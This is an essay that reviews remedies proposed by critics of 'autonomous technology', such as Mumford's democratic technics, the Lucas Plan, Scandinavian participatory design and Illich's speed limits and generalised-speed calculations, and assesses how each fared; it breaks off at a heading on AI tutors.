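# Remedies proposed by critics of autonomous technology, and how they fared

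## What problem were these remedies meant to solve?

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technology as a whole develops by its own requirements, and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. The term does not refer specifically to self-driving machines. Novelists, poets and scientists had voiced this worry since the early nineteenth century. From the 1950s to the 1980s, a handful of critics in Europe and the Americas developed it into an account of modern society, and most of them also proposed remedies. These included village-scale machinery, agreed shutdowns of whole systems, private refusal, and panels of citizens who question experts.

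Taken literally, the thesis sounds absurd, since machines have no wishes. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) granted that it was "patently bizarre" on the surface, but he found versions of it in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Even Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, cited runaway technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner therefore looked for a form of the thesis that a sensible person could hold. One good version concerns the car.

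### What a car requires

A car bought to get to work faster is useless without fuel, repair shops, parts factories and roads, each of which needs suppliers of its own. Winner called this the technological imperative. His definition, which appeals to no hidden forces, is that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Whoever chooses the technology must therefore also provide what it needs. A society that has settled on cars pays for highways that it never separately chose, and once people depend on cars for work and food, anyone who objects to the next highway looks like a crank. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, because the first decision commits the parents to many others.

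Cars change more than the roads. Shops and employers move to where drivers can reach them, distances grow, and people who had managed without a car come to need one. Social life changes too. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) imagined two neighbours, one driving and one on foot, who meet in the street and try to arrange a dinner. The driver honks and shouts, the walker can't make out the words, a second car honks from behind, and the driver has to move on. In Los Angeles, he added, the streets and local habits are so centred on the car that walking can itself cause alarm. Police in San Diego repeatedly arrested a young man who liked long walks at night before the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour.

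Every driver in this story stays in control of the car, but nobody chose the city that all the drivers together produced, and no single driver can now choose a different one. "Autonomous" here has its political meaning of self-governing, subject to no outside law. One would expect human will to be the outside law that governs technology. If technology develops by its own requirements instead, people have lost that much say over their lives. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, writing about Winner's book, locates the loss in whatever people have already built. They argue over whether to allow driverless cars but take for granted a world of cars, power plants and international travel.

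### Five critics

Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux and was also a lay theologian. He gave the thesis its most sweeping form in *La technique* (1954), which appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, after the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it. His central word, technique, covers all methods that people choose for their efficiency, in organisation and persuasion as well as in machinery. An assembly line is technique, and Elwell (2026) explains in *Technique and Control* that a bureaucracy, an advertising campaign and the habit of looking for the most efficient route to any goal are too.

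Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American critic of cities and architecture. Lybeck notes in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford* that scholars often credit him with founding the history of technology in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), Mumford argued that large, centrally controlled systems had existed beside small, worker-directed ones since late neolithic times, so the problem he described was much older than the factory.

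Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Vienna-born Catholic priest, ran a study centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. In *Deschooling Society* (1971) and *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he argued that schools, hospitals and transport systems defeat their own purposes once they grow past a certain scale.

E. F. Schumacher (1911–1977), a German-born economist, advised Britain's National Coal Board for two decades and wrote *Small Is Beautiful* (1973). He held that technology, although people make it, tends to follow its own laws and has no built-in stopping point. He is best known for advocating tools that poor communities could afford and repair.

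Winner (born 1944) is the youngest of the five and the most guarded. He studied political theory at Berkeley during the student revolts and spent much of his career at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. *Autonomous Technology* is partly a study of the other four, and *The Whale and the Reactor* contains his best-known essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?"

### Side effects, or a kind of law?

In 1977 Winner divided the reformers of his day by how they saw the problem with technology. In his account, most people with any influence on policy saw it as one of side effects, such as smog from cars and noise from airports. They wanted to predict the risks, put a price on the damage, share the costs more fairly and pass rules through ordinary political bargaining. A typical question was how much the public would pay for pollution-free cars. In Winner's phrase, they thought that technology *requires*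 legislation. He included in this group the ecology movement, Ralph Nader's consumer campaigns and technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely social effects to guide public decisions. He conceded that this outlook had already influenced major environmental and consumer laws.

Winner thought that technology *is* legislation. Like a statute, a road network limits what people can do. It determines which jobs they can reach, how long their day is, and whether a child can visit a friend alone, though no parliament has to pass these rules and no police force has to enforce them. If engineers eliminated the exhaust from every car in Los Angeles, they would have fixed a side effect, but people would still have to drive.

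The tomato harvester shows how the two views differ in practice. Researchers at the University of California began work in the late 1940s on a machine that cuts tomato plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it. According to Winner, it saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had removed an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had planned this, and two researchers who studied the controversy expressly cleared the inventors of any such aim. People who see the lost jobs as a side effect will want to compensate or retrain the pickers, while those who see the harvester as a kind of law will want a say in what the university's engineers work on before they start. Lawyers for a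 group of farm workers took roughly the second view when they asked a court to stop the university from spending tax money on such projects. The university answered that their argument would rule out all research with any practical use.

What counts as a remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is side effects, better rules are enough, without changing the machinery. But if using the machinery itself imposes rules on people, they need different machinery, firm limits on it, or a different way of choosing it. Winner suspected that regulation mostly makes existing arrangements look better while they continue as before, because the decision to use a technology at all usually matters more than any decision about how to use it.

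He probably drew the line too sharply. One of his own later examples is the 1970s movement of disabled people in the United States, who pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing shut them out of public life. Designers had excluded them more through neglect than malice. Cities and companies then rebuilt many of these things, and much of the pressure to do so came from federal law. In this case ordinary legislation changed the law-like part of the technology, which his distinction implied it would not do well.

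If technology is a kind of law, it is odd that hardly anyone remembers debating it. Winner used the term somnambulism, or sleepwalking, for the way people adopt changes that reorder their lives without deliberating on them. He compared this to the American founders sleeping through the Philadelphia convention of 1787 and waking up with a constitution. In his account, people judge a new device only by whether it meets a need, improves on its predecessor, turns a profit or saves trouble. They notice the wider consequences later and call them side effects. For example, none of the engineers who perfected early television, and few of the people who bought sets, meant it to become a universal babysitter. Social scientists began studying its effects on children only after almost thirty years of broadcasting.

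He traced the sleep to two common beliefs. The first is faith in progress, which makes each new invention look like an improvement before anyone has examined it. The second is that technologies are just tools people pick up, use and put down, so engineers seem responsible for how a tool works, but no one seems responsible for how it changes a way of life.

The word also separates Winner from determinists, who hold that technical change drives social change and leaves people little choice. He thought this far too strong, because real choices do come up along the way. A strict determinist has no reason to propose a remedy, but one makes sense if people are only sleepwalking through those choices and can wake up to them.

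### What each remedy would change

The critics disagreed about where to intervene. The table sorts their remedies by what each would change, with the car again as the example.

| What should change | Remedy | What it could mean for the car |
|---|---|---|
| The tools | Mumford's democratic technics (small-scale production under the direction of the people doing the work); Schumacher's appropriate technology (tools that fit local skills, resources and needs) | Vehicles that a local workshop can build and repair |
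| The limits on tools | Illich's convivial tools (ones that people can use as much or as little as they like, for their own purposes) | A ceiling on speed, so that walking and cycling stay practical |
| What people know about their dependence | Winner's epistemological Luddism (disconnecting a system for a time, by agreement, to learn what it does to and for its users) | A month without cars, with careful notes |
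| Personal conduct | Ellul's non-conformism (refusing on principle a technique that others take for granted) | Not owning one |
| Who decides | Participatory technology assessment (lay citizens question experts and write recommendations) | Residents question the engineers before construction starts |

The rows overlap. For example, a town that runs its own bicycle workshop has changed its tools and, to some extent, who decides about them. Technology assessment is harder to place, because Winner had grouped it with the side-effects school and complained that its practitioners measured the treadmarks after the bulldozer had gone by. But he had in mind assessment by experts. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner (2021) recalled asking, in the movement's early years, why assessment should not be open to all citizens. Opening it to them follows from his theory. As Schraube (2021) explains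 in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, if innovation resembles lawmaking, it needs public deliberation as lawmaking does.

### The people who reject the diagnosis

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject the idea that technology develops by its own requirements. They hold that particular people with money and power decide what gets built. Elwell, who admires Ellul, reports that academics routinely accuse Ellul of technological determinism. The industrial economist Seymour Melman, whom Winner quotes as an objection to his own argument, said of the arms race, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman worried that people who blame the weapons system stop looking for the officials who run it.

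These opponents can cite plenty of historical evidence, including some of Winner's own cases. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on untested moulding machines for his reaper works in Chicago. They made worse castings at higher cost, and he gave them up after three years. By then unskilled men on the new machines had replaced the organised moulders and the union had been destroyed, as McCormick had wanted, so no technical requirement explains the purchase. People's choices also shaped the car-dependent city. Robert Moses, who built New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s, favoured the car over mass transit and vetoed a railway extension to the public beach he had created.

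Winner accepted most of this. He called the search for the people behind a technology a needed corrective, and offered his own theory as a complement to it. But he denied that the search explains everything, since Moses's highways kept shaping New York after his alliances fell apart. This is a good reply, but it defends only the claim that built things constrain people long after the builders have gone, which is much weaker than Ellul's claim that technique as a whole runs itself.

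### Three tests

We can find out what became of a remedy without settling whether the problem came from the technology's own requirements or from the groups promoting it. Suppose a town closes its centre to cars. One resident may blame the old traffic on the requirements of the car and another on the road lobby, but they can still agree on whether the closure happened, whether it was still in force ten years later, and who now draws up the street plan.

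Each remedy is judged by the same three tests, whatever its author's theory. The first is adoption, meaning whether anyone beyond the author and a few friends put the remedy into practice, and on what scale. The second is durability, meaning whether the practice outlasted its first enthusiasts and its first source of funding. The third is whether people who had merely lived with a technology gained some power over its design, limits or use.

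A remedy can do well on two of these and fail the third. A small, cheap, repairable machine may sell in the millions for decades while the same few firms still decide what it can do. The effect on who decides bears most directly on the original complaint, which was about the direction of technology, but is also the hardest to establish. People on a panel can question experts and write a sensible report, yet change nothing because nobody with power over the project has to read it.

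## What did Mumford mean by democratic technics, and did anyone build them?

In his 1964 essay, Mumford used "democratic technics" to mean small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. It can use machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer still directs the work. Mumford thought it could never achieve anything on a grand scale, but that it recovered well from disaster because it was widespread and made modest demands. Even under oppressive rulers, the weavers of Damascus and the potters of Athens kept some say over what they made.

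Mumford dated authoritarian technics to around the fourth millennium BC, when kings first gathered scattered village labour into one organisation. Its earliest machines were work gangs, armies and bureaucracies, whose specialised, replaceable parts were people. Together they could exert thousands of horsepower before people harnessed horses. But these machines depended on obedience, and a single break in the chain of command could stop one. Villages also resisted them. Even the Roman Empire found it easier to leave local government largely alone once it had collected its taxes.

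Mumford's worry about his own time follows from that weakness, because automation removes the people who might disobey, and with them the main check on the system. He also thought the system no longer had a king at its centre to confront, since managers and scientists served it as much as they ran it. He admitted that other scholars had not yet properly criticised his historical account, but a reader can doubt the part about the pharaohs and still use the definition.

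Mumford's definition covers both the size of the operation and who directs it. He linked the two because he thought that democracy was most visible in small groups whose members meet face to face, and that large organisations run most efficiently when the people in them have no purposes of their own. He therefore argued that it was much easier to abolish democracy by giving all authority to the people at the top than to introduce it into a centrally directed organisation.

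### The bribe

Most people in rich countries are not physically forced to work, so Mumford had to explain why they put up with authoritarian technics. He argued that they accept a "magnificent bribe." Ancient systems kept their comforts for a minority, while the modern one offers everybody food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education. In return, people must ask for nothing the system does not provide, and take what it does in the quantities the system requires. For example, a commuter can have a car but can't ask for a city where nobody needs one.

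Mumford's account, unlike Winner's idea of sleepwalking, explains how people could see the drawbacks of a car-dependent city and still want the car. If they do, pointing out the drawbacks will not be enough, because they have reasons for taking the deal. Mumford conceded that the goods were real and many of them admirable, but he objected that they came as a package: "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains." That is an exaggeration, as his own examples show. He praised mothers who were already taking back some control of childbirth from hospital routine.

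Mumford wanted people to direct the whole process, even if that meant producing less, "gladly sacrificing mere quantity in order to restore qualitative choice." He wanted authority to move to individuals and self-governing groups, and he wanted people to cut the system back until they could intervene in it and use it for their own purposes. He suggested redesigning cities for walkers and spending leisure on skilled work that mass production can't do. He also told the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who had to take over by hand when his spacecraft's automatic controls malfunctioned. Glenn is a good example because he took control without giving up the spacecraft. But Mumford did not say how far to cut the system back or who would do it, and he admitted that the subject was too big for the end of an essay.

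### Walking out

*The Pentagon of Power* (1970) closes with a different remedy. Mumford wrote that for people who have stopped believing in the myth of the machine, "the gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically" once they choose to leave. A historian who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books found this unconvincing even as rhetoric, and said Mumford had no idea how to get rid of the system, what would happen if people managed it, or what they would have to do afterwards. Apart from supporting local conservation campaigns, he proposed only a change of mind. The reviewer also thought Mumford understated the benefits of modern technology, because no preindustrial society had abolished famine on a large scale for long.

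The remedy looks less evasive given Mumford's psychology. Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, argues that Mumford drew heavily on Freud and saw modern machinery as an expression of a disturbed inner life, in which the urge to control had outgrown the urge to live. A remedy based on that view would naturally start with the mind. On Swer's reading, Mumford wrote his long histories to bring a whole society's buried past into the open, as an analyst does for a patient.

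It still isn't much of a programme, because it doesn't set out who should stop doing what, in what order, or how they would live in the meantime. The bribe makes that last question pressing, because anyone who leaves the system loses its food, transport and medical care unless somebody has already built another way to supply them. Individuals can refuse particular technologies on principle, but a general walkout would need democratic technics to exist first.

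### Mumford the planner

Mumford had worked on practical alternatives decades earlier, when he was more hopeful. *Lewis Mumford* (Blake, 1991) recounts that in the 1920s and 1930s he expected social science and the newer industrial inventions to strengthen community life, and lost that confidence only in the late 1940s, after totalitarianism and Hiroshima. The Scottish planner Patrick Geddes gave him the idea of planning a whole region together, from the mountains to the sea. One of his closest allies was Benton MacKaye, the conservationist who proposed the Appalachian Trail.

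In 1923 Mumford and MacKaye helped found the Regional Planning Association of America, a small group that wanted to move people and industry out of crowded cities and into new towns. Two architects in the group, Clarence Stein and Henry Wright, designed Sunnyside Gardens, a housing development in Queens with shared gardens, where Mumford lived for about a decade. They later designed Radburn, in New Jersey, which kept walkers and cars on separate routes. They planned it for about 25,000 people, but the Depression halted construction with only a small part finished.

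Both places are still standing, so this work was adopted on a small scale and lasted. It did less to change who decides, since architects and a housing company had settled the plans before the residents arrived. An essay in The American Interest, hostile to Mumford throughout, accuses him of redesigning neighbourhoods in his head without talking to the people who lived in them. It cites his 1946 proposal that the United Nations take over as much as 3,000 acres of Manhattan, and notes that the economist Friedrich Hayek mocked him for thinking planners could learn to take in a multitude of economic and social facts at once. The essay is unfair in places, omitting, for instance, Mumford's opposition to Robert Moses's plans for New York. But its main objection is sound, and by Mumford's own later definition a garden suburb that experts design for other people is not democratic technics, however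 small it is.

### The Lucas Plan

The best-known attempt by workers to redirect a modern factory took place at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that made aircraft systems and equipment, about half of them for defence. The company laid off some 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) reconstructs the episode from letters and government files. From 1969 onwards, shop stewards (workplace union representatives) from the company's thirteen sites began to meet, and they formed a "combine committee" that cut across their separate unions. In November 1974 some thirty-three of its members met Tony Benn, the industry secretary in the Labour government, who encouraged them to write a plan for the company.

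The stewards collected ideas from each site and reviewed them at quarterly meetings. Smith (2014), in *Socially Useful Production*, stresses that the workers also analysed their own skills, machinery and organisation, so that the proposals started from what the factories could do. In January 1976 they presented the plan to reporters in the upstairs room of a London pub. It ran to about 200 pages and contained some 150 product ideas, along with market analysis, according to *Lucas Plan* by MayDay Rooms, an archive that holds papers from the campaign. The products included dialysis machines, heat pumps, a small vehicle for children with spina bifida and a bus that could also run on railway tracks. MayDay Rooms also lists wind turbines and hybrid power packs.

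The plan aimed to protect members' jobs if the aerospace industry shrank further and to include some products useful to the public at large, according to the committee's own summary, the *Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee Corporate Plan* (1976). The stewards also wanted to redesign the jobs themselves. They wrote that most union activity had stayed within narrow economic limits, and that they meant to question what they made and how. This brings the plan close to Mumford, who thought a fair share of the goods was no substitute for directing the work.

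Management rejected the plan within about three months. It replied that defence cuts had hardly touched the company and that military aircraft were socially useful too, because the country needed them. It refused to recognise the combine committee and told the stewards to take their ideas to the consultation bodies at each site. Mike Cooley, one of the committee's leaders, thought the company's real objection was to the shift of power to its workers.

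The stewards then turned to the government, where Eric Varley had replaced Benn. Some of the ministers' objections were economic. Les Huckfield, one of Varley's junior ministers, expected a large-scale move from military to civilian work to take about five years. He pointed out that a company has to win new markets, often through years of heavy investment, and that new jobs at Lucas might come at the expense of jobs at firms making similar products. He also valued defence exports, which he put at about £850 million a year.

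Mostly, though, ministers told the stewards to go through recognised union channels, as did management. That meant the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which would not deal with them officially, saying in 1978 that its constitution made no provision for recognising combine committees. The Confederation did agree to a working group on threatened sites that included some combine members, but its talks with management were about employment in general. Lucas never carried out the plan.

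Nobody knows whether the products would have sold. In a 1982 review for *Marxism Today*, which McLoughlin quotes, Grahame Thompson accepted that the prototypes were technically feasible but found no argument that they would be profitable. He thought the committee should have concentrated on a few marketable ones. The plan also relied on the state as its main customer, so it required changes in government purchasing as well as in what management chose to produce.

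Smith puts more weight on politics. Supporters carried the idea into polytechnics, left-wing councils and community workshops, and he argues that the rise of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives ended this work. That may explain why the wider movement died, but not the original refusals, which all came while Labour was in office.

### Unions and workplace computers in Scandinavia

Scandinavian unions got further, perhaps because they asked for less. They wanted a say in the computer systems their members would use, and left the choice of products to the employer. Ehn, who took part in this work, traces it in *Scandinavian Design* to the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's collaboration with the country's metalworkers' union from 1971 to 1973. According to Bauhaus Dessau, unions and researchers in Sweden and Denmark followed with projects called DEMOS and DUE, and new labour laws strengthened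 the unions' position. In Norway, a 1975 national agreement between employers and unions gave workers a right to information about new computer systems and let them elect representatives to deal with those systems.

These early projects mainly helped workers understand and bargain over systems that other people had designed. The next project, UTOPIA, set out to design a system. According to Sjögren and Sundblad's *Co-operative Design*, it began in 1981 on the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions. Computers were replacing older ways of laying out newspaper pages, and typographers stood to lose their craft. Researchers and typographers worked out together what a skilled person should be able to do with a page on a screen. Suitable equipment was not yet available, so they built mock-ups out of wood and paper and tried out the work on those. Of all these cases, UTOPIA comes closest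 to Mumford's craftsman directing a machine.

The method became an established discipline called participatory design, with its own conferences, but the workers' influence did not spread so well. According to *Creating Conditions Participation*, the experience often reached only the people directly involved in a project, and only while it ran. The critics Jørgen Bansler and Philip Kraft claimed in 1992 that the research had had little or no effect on society, which some of the researchers disputed. Smith, quoted by the STEPS Centre, concedes that participatory design had a wider influence, but in forms that served employers more than labour. People inside the field have also been uneasy about this. In *Participatory Design that Matters* (2018), Bødker and Kyng, who had both worked on UTOPIA, urged their colleagues to take on bigger issues as corporate interests reached into life at large.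 Companies had found that they could consult users about a product without giving them any power over whether to introduce it.

Neither the British nor the Scandinavian work drew on Mumford's ideas. The Lucas stewards were reacting to redundancies, and their ideas came from trade unionism and the campaign for disarmament. The Scandinavians were committed to industrial democracy, and some took inspiration from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a study of how management takes the skill out of work. Both fit the central point of Mumford's definition, that the people doing the work should direct it. They are therefore useful tests of his remedy, though they don't show that he persuaded anyone to try it.

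### Has the world of the craftsman gone?

Winner found Mumford's appeal to the craft tradition unconvincing, because "the world that supported that tradition and gave it meaning has vanished." A revival could add some handmade things, but he dismissed this as decoration at the edges. He had in mind partly the counterculture of the late 1960s, whose members changed their clothes and music but left intact the technical networks they lived on. Managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms too. He argued that existing technologies already took up the space and resources, and that nobody knew how to move from them to something different.

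This argument against going back to handicraft is hard to answer, but large-scale production does not have to be controlled from the top. The Lucas workers wanted to build their dialysis machines with industrial skills and equipment, and the typographers accepted that pages would move to the screen. Winner himself, in the same chapter, counted worker self-management in factories and bureaucracies among the hopeful experiments of the day, and he thought people could design systems of production, energy and transport to suit a self-governing society.

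Mumford's reason for preferring small groups still has some force, though. Workers spread over thirteen sites can't all meet face to face, so they need delegates, and at Lucas the company and the unions could stop the delegates by declining to recognise them. Schumacher's small-scale tools would avoid that problem, but they are poorly suited to building aircraft or dialysis machines. A large firm also can't easily accept less output in exchange for more choice, as Mumford recommended, while its competitors go on as before. The Lucas workers were held back by their lack of authority over the factories and the public money that paid for much of the work, rather than by the disappearance of the old crafts, since they had plenty of skill. Neither the plan nor Mumford's essay gave them a way to get that authority.

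## Can one tell when a tool has begun to defeat its own purpose?

Mumford wanted people to cut large systems back, but he did not say how far. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) tried to work out where growth should stop. He used "tool" for institutions such as schools and hospitals as well as for machines. He argued that a growing tool passes two watersheds, or turning points: at the first it starts to do its job demonstrably well, and at the second further growth starts to undo that work.

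His main example is medicine. He dated its first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Quinine controlled malaria, clean water kept infants alive, and anyone could measure the gains. He dated the second to the mid-1950s. By then, he argued, doctors were creating new illnesses, such as drug-resistant infections, and society was spending huge sums to prolong the lives of very sick people. Professionals had also pushed aside the relatives who had done much of the nursing, so demand for medical services outgrew what doctors could supply. He added that the argument did not depend on the exact years.

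This reversal is usually called counterproductivity, and the claim has a mild form and a strong one. In the mild form, one more scan may do a patient more harm than good even though the hospital still saves many lives. In the strong form, the hospital does so much harm that its patients would be better off without it. Illich defined the second watershed by the rising harm of each further step, which supports only the mild form, but he often wrote as if he had shown the strong one. He called professional medicine a major threat to health, but conceded that nobody can measure harms such as loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering. Unlike the first watershed, which rests on measurements, the second therefore rests largely on his judgement, at least for medicine.

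### When people can't do without it

People normally drop a tool that has stopped helping them. Illich's second idea, radical monopoly, explains why they sometimes can't. An ordinary monopoly restricts the choice of brand. If one company sells all the soft drinks in a country, a thirsty person can still drink water. In a radical monopoly, one kind of tool reshapes its surroundings so that people can no longer do without it. Illich wrote that cars had practically ruled out walking and cycling in Los Angeles, whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets.

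*Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973) gives the simpler example of shoes. Many Latin Americans had always walked barefoot or in locally made sandals. Then some South American countries began to keep barefoot people out of schools, jobs and public services. This required no conspiracy with the shoe industry. People could walk barefoot as well as before, but they could no longer take part in ordinary life without shoes.

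He described schooling in the same way. Schools had always been scarce, but people could still learn elsewhere. Once the law made schools compulsory and free, people who had learned on the job counted as uneducated, and jobs began to require the schooling they lacked. He thought that beyond some point compulsory schooling damages the environment in which people learn by watching and doing, though he did not measure where that point lies.

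A radical monopoly can form around a tool that still works well. Illich thought that even clean and equally shared electricity might become one. The worst case is a tool that has passed its second watershed after people have lost the alternatives, and he thought cars had reached that stage.

### Sixteen hundred hours a year

Illich gave a number for one case, transport. He wrote in *Energy and Equity* that the typical American man devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. He spends some of those hours driving, parking and sitting in traffic, and the rest earning the money for the car, fuel, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. He travels 7,500 miles a year, so he averages less than five miles an hour. Illich added that people in countries without a transport industry walk at about the same speed.

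He gave neither a source nor a breakdown, and the total looks too high for a typical earner. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. Even if parking and idling took another 300, his total would still require the driver to work 1,000 hours to pay for the car, which is half of a 2,000-hour working year.

The French engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a friend of Illich's, made a more careful estimate from French data for 1967. He divided the yearly cost of a car by the owner's hourly income to get the hours of work it required, added the hours spent travelling and looking after the car, and divided the yearly distance by the total. The result is known as generalised speed, or effective speed. Héran reproduces the results in *About the effective speed of transport modes*. A farm worker with a Citroën 2CV, a very cheap car, averaged 8 km/h by car and 12 km/h by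 bicycle. A senior executive in Paris averaged 14 km/h by either. The car compared less well with the bicycle for people on low wages because they had to work longer to pay for it.

Dupuy himself pointed out two weaknesses. Most employees can't shorten their working day by selling their car, so the hours saved on the road and the hours spent earning are not really interchangeable. Work also brings company and a place in society, which sitting in traffic does not. Héran adds that the averages mix long rural drives with short urban ones.

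Dupuy's team also took their cost figures from a motoring magazine that assumed new cars, although many drivers buy used ones and do their own repairs. Héran (2014), in *Automobile versus bicyclette*, puts the proper cost per passenger about a third lower. By his rough estimate, French hourly wages rose by about 150% after inflation between 1967 and 2012, while the cost of driving a kilometre rose by about 30%. The generalised speed of the average car rose from 14.4 to 22.6 km/h, and that of the bicycle only from 12.2 to 13. On Héran's figures, the situation had improved a great deal and cyclists kept their advantage only in cities, whereas Dupuy had maintained as late as 2002 that it was probably getting worse.

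### Why faster travel doesn't become slower by itself

Héran turned Dupuy's method into a formula. Let *v* be the average speed from door to door, *k* the cost per kilometre and *w* the hourly wage. Each kilometre takes 1/*v* hours to travel and *k*/*w* hours to pay for, so the generalised speed *G* is given by

1/*G* = 1/*v* + *k*/*w*

Suppose a car averages 40 km/h, costs €0.40 a kilometre and belongs to someone who earns €16 an hour. Each kilometre takes a minute and a half to drive and a minute and a half of work to pay for, three minutes in all, so *G* is 20 km/h. The table shows what happens when the car gets faster while the cost per kilometre and the wage stay the same.

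| Speed on the road (km/h) | Minutes driving per km | Minutes earning per km | Generalised speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 26.7 |
| 160 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 32.0 |

Each doubling of speed helps less than the one before, because it doesn't reduce the minute and a half spent earning the cost of each kilometre. However fast the car goes, its effective speed *G* can never exceed *w*/*k*, which here is 40 km/h. But *G* always rises with the car's speed *v*, because its slope, (*G*/*v*)², is always positive. It therefore has no turning point at 15 miles an hour, the speed above which Illich thought a society starts to lose time.

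The formula therefore shows diminishing returns, which are common and often harmless. For a real reversal, something else has to change as speed rises, such as the cost per kilometre. Going from 40 to 80 km/h saves the driver in the table three quarters of a minute per kilometre, which is worth €0.20 at €16 an hour. If the faster car costs more than €0.60 a kilometre instead of €0.40, its owner ends up slower overall. *G* starts to fall when each extra kilometre per hour raises the cost per kilometre by more than *w*/*v*². This threshold drops from one cent at 40 km/h to a quarter of a cent at 80 km/h, so a reversal becomes more likely as speeds rise.

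Héran gets a reversal by counting the harm that fast cars do to other people as well as the driver's costs. Noise, accidents and the space that roads take up all increase steeply at high speeds. With these included, generalised speed rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is hard to locate. Héran cites an estimate by the economist Carnis that put the best speed on French roads between towns, excluding motorways, at about 84 km/h, far above Illich's limit. For cities Héran suggests about 30 km/h, but this is a judgement, because he says the best speed there is practically impossible to calculate.

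Congestion can cause a reversal too. If a new road attracts so many drivers that the average speed falls from 40 to 20 km/h, generalised speed drops from 20 to 13.3 km/h. Because the cause is the number of cars, a lower speed limit wouldn't necessarily fix it.

Illich relied most on the argument that faster travel increases the distances people have to cover. Someone who travels 30 km a day at 40 km/h spends 90 minutes on it, 45 travelling and 45 earning the money to cover the cost. At 80 km/h the same trips take about 68 minutes in total. But if homes and workplaces move apart until the daily distance is 40 km, the total returns to 90 minutes, and beyond that the faster traveller loses time. Something like this does seem to happen. Héran cites the transport researcher Zahavi, who found in 1973 that people spend about an hour a day travelling however fast they can go, which suggests that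 they use extra speed mainly to go farther.

Travelling farther can be worth it, since it lets people reach more jobs, shops and friends. Héran replies that people do not make more trips than before, and that residents of a dense city centre can reach two to three times as many destinations in a given time as people in the outer suburbs, despite slower traffic. This is a reasonable case for compact cities, but it does not show that drivers would save time by cycling.

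The formula counts only the traveller's own hours, so it misses part of Illich's complaint. He wrote that a few car owners in Bombay held up thousands of cyclists, and that highways cut neighbours off from each other. A driver's generalised speed does not include the time lost by someone who now has to walk half a mile to find a crossing because of fast traffic.

### Who should set the limit

Illich divided the work of setting limits between researchers and the public. Researchers would do what he called counterfoil research, looking for early signs that a tool was becoming destructive and for designs that leave people more freedom. In transport, they would first establish that some limit is necessary and then find the range in which the critical speed lies. Each community would decide how much inequality, hurry and dependence to accept in return for more speed.

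Illich left the last step, setting the limit, to politics because he did not trust experts with it. He thought they would set it just below the level at which people start to complain loudly, and keep the system growing. Experts can find the speed above which traffic drives pedestrians off the road, but they can't determine how much of that a town ought to put up with. Illich expected the answers to be temporary agreements on particular limits, which people would keep adjusting.

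He wanted to set these limits in law and thought existing legal systems were adequate for this. Most constitutions, he pointed out, do not stop a legislature from capping efficiency or professional privilege. He also admired the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, in which a citizen can face a corporation as a formal equal and argue over one specific harm. He knew that judges and legislators usually favoured growth, and he warned against high hopes, but he distinguished the procedure from the purposes it had served so far.

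Illich's proposal for a ceiling is more definite than anything Mumford proposed, but he declined to discuss the political strategy its supporters would need to win. He thought no government of the day, except possibly Mao's, could restructure society in this way, and he expected a sudden collapse of confidence in major institutions to create the opportunity.

### Thirty kilometres an hour

The urban speed limit is the nearest thing to an adopted ceiling. Héran writes that ideas like Illich's contributed directly to the first Dutch policies for slowing traffic in the 1970s, when residents, pedestrians and cyclists together demanded tight control of cars. In the 1980s, German planners extended the approach from single streets to whole zones with a 30 km/h limit, and then to whole cities. Strasbourg, Grenoble and other French cities followed. In the cities that have gone furthest, the slow zones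 cover about 80% of the street network. Cycling in Berlin grew from 2% of trips in 1974 to 13% in 2008. Héran observes that such cities have not suffered the economic decline that standard theory would predict.

This has been adopted on a large scale and has lasted for decades. It is uncertain how much Illich contributed, since Héran gives no evidence for the link and people could want safe streets for their children without a theory of industrial society. The limits are also much weaker than his. He wanted to hold every vehicle, including trains, close to bicycle speed, while a driver who leaves a 30 km/h zone can be on a motorway a few minutes later. The Dutch residents gained some influence over decisions about their own streets, but hardly any over the wider road network.

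The calculation has been more widely adopted than the ceiling. French writers on degrowth, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, still use it. Héran mentions an essay on cars by Cheynet (2003) and Serge Latouche's *La Mégamachine* (2004). Transport economists have kept a milder version. Crozet (2017) argues that speed is a gain only under certain conditions, and in a later article recommends generalised speed, with social and environmental costs added, as a guide for public policy. The planner Emmanuel Munch (2024), in *On ne peut plus valoriser les transports en s'appuyant sur des théories*, argues that observation contradicts the time savings planners claim for new motorways. He was writing during the dispute over the A69 between Toulouse and Castres, one of about fifty road projects that local groups in France were fighting.

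### AI tutors as a test

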